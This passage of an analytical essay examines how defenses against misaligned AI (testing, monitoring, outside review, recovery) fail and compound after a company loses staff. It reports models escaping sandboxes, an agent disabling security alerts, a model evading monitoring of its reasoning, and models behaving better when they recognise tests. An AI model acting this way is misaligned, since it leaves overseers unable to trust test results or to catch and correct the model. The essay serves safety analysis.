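chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

If a model misbehaves in about one of every 100,000 sessions, a random sample of 300,000 sessions has a 95% chance of including a case. The chance falls to 63% if the company cuts its sample to 100,000, and to under 10% if it cuts it to 10,000. Even if the sample includes a case, the monitor has to recognize it, and somebody has to read the alert before the model misbehaves again. A backlog could leave a correct alert unread for days.

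Monitors also have gaps their owners don't know about. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, which it had found by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months, longer than any of the others known by then.

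Anthropic also disclosed in August that a gap in one of its filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The filter concerned chemical and biological weapons rather than misaligned models, but the gap is a textbook dormant failure, and a misalignment monitor could have the same fault.

A model can weaken its own monitoring without any hidden aim. OpenAI found that one of its agents had switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had applied the instruction to monitoring notifications. OpenAI also reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

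### Outside review and the regulator

Outside evaluators bring different habits, and their requests for access can be useful in themselves. Anthropic found its January incident while preparing to meet one. Three outside organizations, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). But the companies that build the models still do much of the testing internally (Business Standard, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*).

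Evaluators depend on the developer's staff to set up access, explain the records and answer questions. When a third of the safety staff have left, those who remain have less time to help, and the evaluators may not get answers until after the release. A few evaluation organizations serve several developers at once, so an industry-wide incident would strain them too.

The regulator relies mostly on reports, and these won't include a model's aim if nobody has noticed it. The regulator can still ask whether the company skipped its tests or let its alerts pile up, and an experienced inspector might learn more that way than by examining the model. Nobody seems to have measured how often a regulator would recognize a misaligned model.

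### Recovery after harm begins

If all of this fails, the model eventually does something harmful, such as giving itself new permissions and deleting the records of the change. The company can then shut the model down, revoke its credentials and restore the lost data. Recovery doesn't require anyone to understand the model's goals, so it could work even if every earlier check gave the wrong result.

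It does require people who can act within minutes and have practiced doing so. In July, a version of the suspect model at OpenAI stayed in use for days after staff believed they had shut everything down, even though the company had plenty of money and engineers. Some harm is also irreversible, such as the spread of stolen data. A model that did slightly poor work in thousands of places would never create an obvious emergency.

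In the headings of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive (not limited to particular situations). If they did, it considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", compared with "likely" for misalignment that is known or limited to certain situations. Its confidence therefore depends more on not having such a model than on being able to contain one.

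### Tests that models recognize

In the Swiss cheese model of accidents, holes in the defenses line up by chance, so each added check may catch what the others missed. This assumption fails if a misaligned AI behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, because adding more tests that it recognizes won't expose it.

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's models after a session whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned the test unprompted in only 2.3% of sessions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who relied on these unprompted remarks would have concluded that the models were getting worse at recognizing tests.

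The ability isn't limited to one company's models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from real ones, and could do so in all six, though not perfectly. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that they act on it.

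Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

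OpenAI found the opposite when its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test, but they didn't always guess its purpose. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly, and 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was whether they could resist malicious instructions.

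Hsu and Arnesen studied only six models and matched tests with real cases only approximately. Their result still shows that test scores do not always make a model look better than it is in real use. OpenAI adds that the models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the scores are somewhat useful for comparing models. They are much less useful for estimating how often a particular model will misbehave.

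By Anthropic's own measure, Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, made a real choice shaped by the belief that it was in a test in 43% of its audit conversations, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without knowing whether the belief made the behavior better or worse, outsiders can't tell which way to correct the audit's result.

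A model recognizing a test is a worse problem than ordinary test error because repeating the test does little to correct for it. Suppose one round of testing misses 30% of misaligned models. A second, independent round would reduce that to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a misaligned model recognizes this style of test and behaves well throughout. One round then misses 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%, and two rounds still miss 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 54.5%. A more realistic test, which models are less likely to recognize, could help much more than a second round.

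Realistic tests take skilled work to write, and they need replacing because, OpenAI says, an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. After a mass departure, a company may have enough people to run last year's tests but not to write new ones, and its testing figures would look as good as before, or better.

### Blind spots that defenses share

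Developers often describe their safety methods as defense in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how different these methods are by checking seven safety techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions in which a technique has a real chance of not working. One is that models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. Another is that judging a piece of work turns out to be nearly as hard as doing it.

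The cheap techniques that fit easily into current training shared most of their failure modes. Learning from AI feedback and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one had the same six of the seven failure modes, and learning from human feedback had five of those six. The seventh, developers' unwillingness to pay for safety, affected none of these techniques because they cost little.

Techniques with different weaknesses exist, but they are more expensive or less developed. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Another, representation engineering, changes the internal patterns that drive a model's behavior. Dung and Mai think these two would pair well because the only weakness they share is that a model may apply what it learned in training to new situations in dangerous ways. They found that weakness in six of the seven techniques they examined.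 The exception is a design for a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act.

Dung and Mai reached these judgments by argument, not experiment, and call them highly exploratory. They list iterated amplification in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They left out testing and monitoring, which they consider promising because these work differently from training methods. Their analysis suggests that a developer's several training methods amount to little more than one layer of defense, but it doesn't show that monitoring has the same gaps.

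Studies of model errors are more relevant to that question, because developers increasingly use AI models to test and monitor other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

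The 60% figure measures how alike two models' wrong answers are, not how often one model fails when the other does, so it isn't the beta factor that engineers use for common-cause failure. Answering exam questions is also very different from spotting sabotage. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to monitoring by having models grade one another's answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One grader put a small model from its own family at 71% correct and a better model from another company at 67%.

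If that carries over to safety work, a monitor built from the same model family as the one it watches may be least likely to flag the errors it would make itself. A company under strain will be more tempted to use such a monitor, because if it has lost its human reviewers, it will probably replace them with the model it already has.

### How the miss rates combine

The table gives invented miss rates for a misaligned model like the one in the example. Each rate is the chance that a defense misses the model, given that every earlier defense has missed it.

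| Defense | Normal conditions | After the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Testing before release | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Monitoring in use | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Outside review | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Regulator | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All five miss | 0.9% | 8.4% |

Under normal conditions, the model's chance of passing all five defenses is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.009. After the shock, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.084, more than nine times as high. All five defenses are still in place, most still catch a fair share of what reaches them, and a manager who looked at any one of them would see only a modest decline.

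Now add a 10% chance that the model falls into a blind spot common to all five, for example because it behaves well in every situation that anyone thought to examine. The other 90% of the time, the rates in the table apply:

- normal conditions: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.009 = 0.108, or 10.8%;
- after the shock: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.084 = 0.176, or 17.6%.

The shock now makes the model only about 1.6 times as likely to pass, because most of the risk already came from the blind spot before the shock. Undoing all the effects of the shock would lower the chance from 17.6% to 10.8%. Removing the blind spot instead, and leaving the company under the same strain, would lower it to 8.4%. With these numbers, making the checks fail in different ways reduces the risk more than restoring the existing checks to perfect order.

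That conclusion depends on the assumed 10% chance of a common blind spot. Below about 7.6%, relieving the strain would help more. Nobody knows the real figure, and it might rise if the company responded to its losses by giving more of the checking to one AI model. At 20%, the chance of passing would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.084 = 26.7%.

The last factor is recovery. If the company could contain half of the cases that got through, including those in the blind spot, the 17.6% would fall to 8.8%. Removing the blind spot would lower it only slightly more, and companies know much better how to practice a shutdown than how to find a weakness nobody has thought of.

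### Reasons to doubt the danger

The most important objection is that nobody has found a model like this. The percentages above apply only if one exists, which Anthropic thinks is very unlikely for its own models. If one model in 100 were misaligned in this way and each had a 17.6% chance of passing, about one model in 570 would be both misaligned and undetected.

The clean record is less reassuring if the tests behind it miss more misaligned models. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned, and that the tests never flag a sound model. If they miss 30% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.015 / 0.965, or 1.6%. If they miss 65%, as in the example of a model that recognizes tests half the time, it falls only to 3.3%. A clean result therefore lowers the estimated risk in both cases, but by less at a company that has let its tests go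 out of date. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", a change it later attributed to greater uncertainty after the summer's incidents. The change was small, but it shows that the earlier rating rested on little evidence.

A second objection is that people become more careful after a shock, as OpenAI did when it paused its training and rewrote its rules for alerts. The added care could easily outweigh the loss of some staff. Some of the miss rates in the example might have fallen if the shock had been an embarrassing incident instead of a mass departure.

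Organizations tend to guard most carefully against the kind of accident they had last. After the summer's break-ins, developers worked hard to stop models from escaping their sandboxes, and the results look impressive. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5 left a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognizing the test. Opus 5.5 scored almost as well (3.3%) with fewer signs of suspicion, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

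Automated monitors don't get tired, which is a strong argument for using them at a company under strain. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives an example in which a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. When the person is exhausted and spots only half, the person alone would miss 50% but the pair would miss 15%, so the AI helps more when the person is performing badly.

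Radpour also warns that this breaks down if people defer to the machine. If the exhausted person accepts whatever the AI reports, the pair misses 30%, twice as much as if their errors were independent. Tired people with a long queue of alerts are the most likely to do that. And a monitor that never tires can still be disconnected, or pointed at the wrong place, for months.

Finally, developers can pause. OpenAI has shown that a company will do this even at some disadvantage to itself, and a pause gives a depleted team time to clear its backlog and replace people. But a company usually pauses because something has visibly gone wrong, and in the example nobody has seen a problem with the model. A pause for some other reason would still help if the company used it to build new kinds of test or bring in evaluators who use different methods. If it only restored the old checks to full strength,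 a model whose misalignment they all miss would pass them again.
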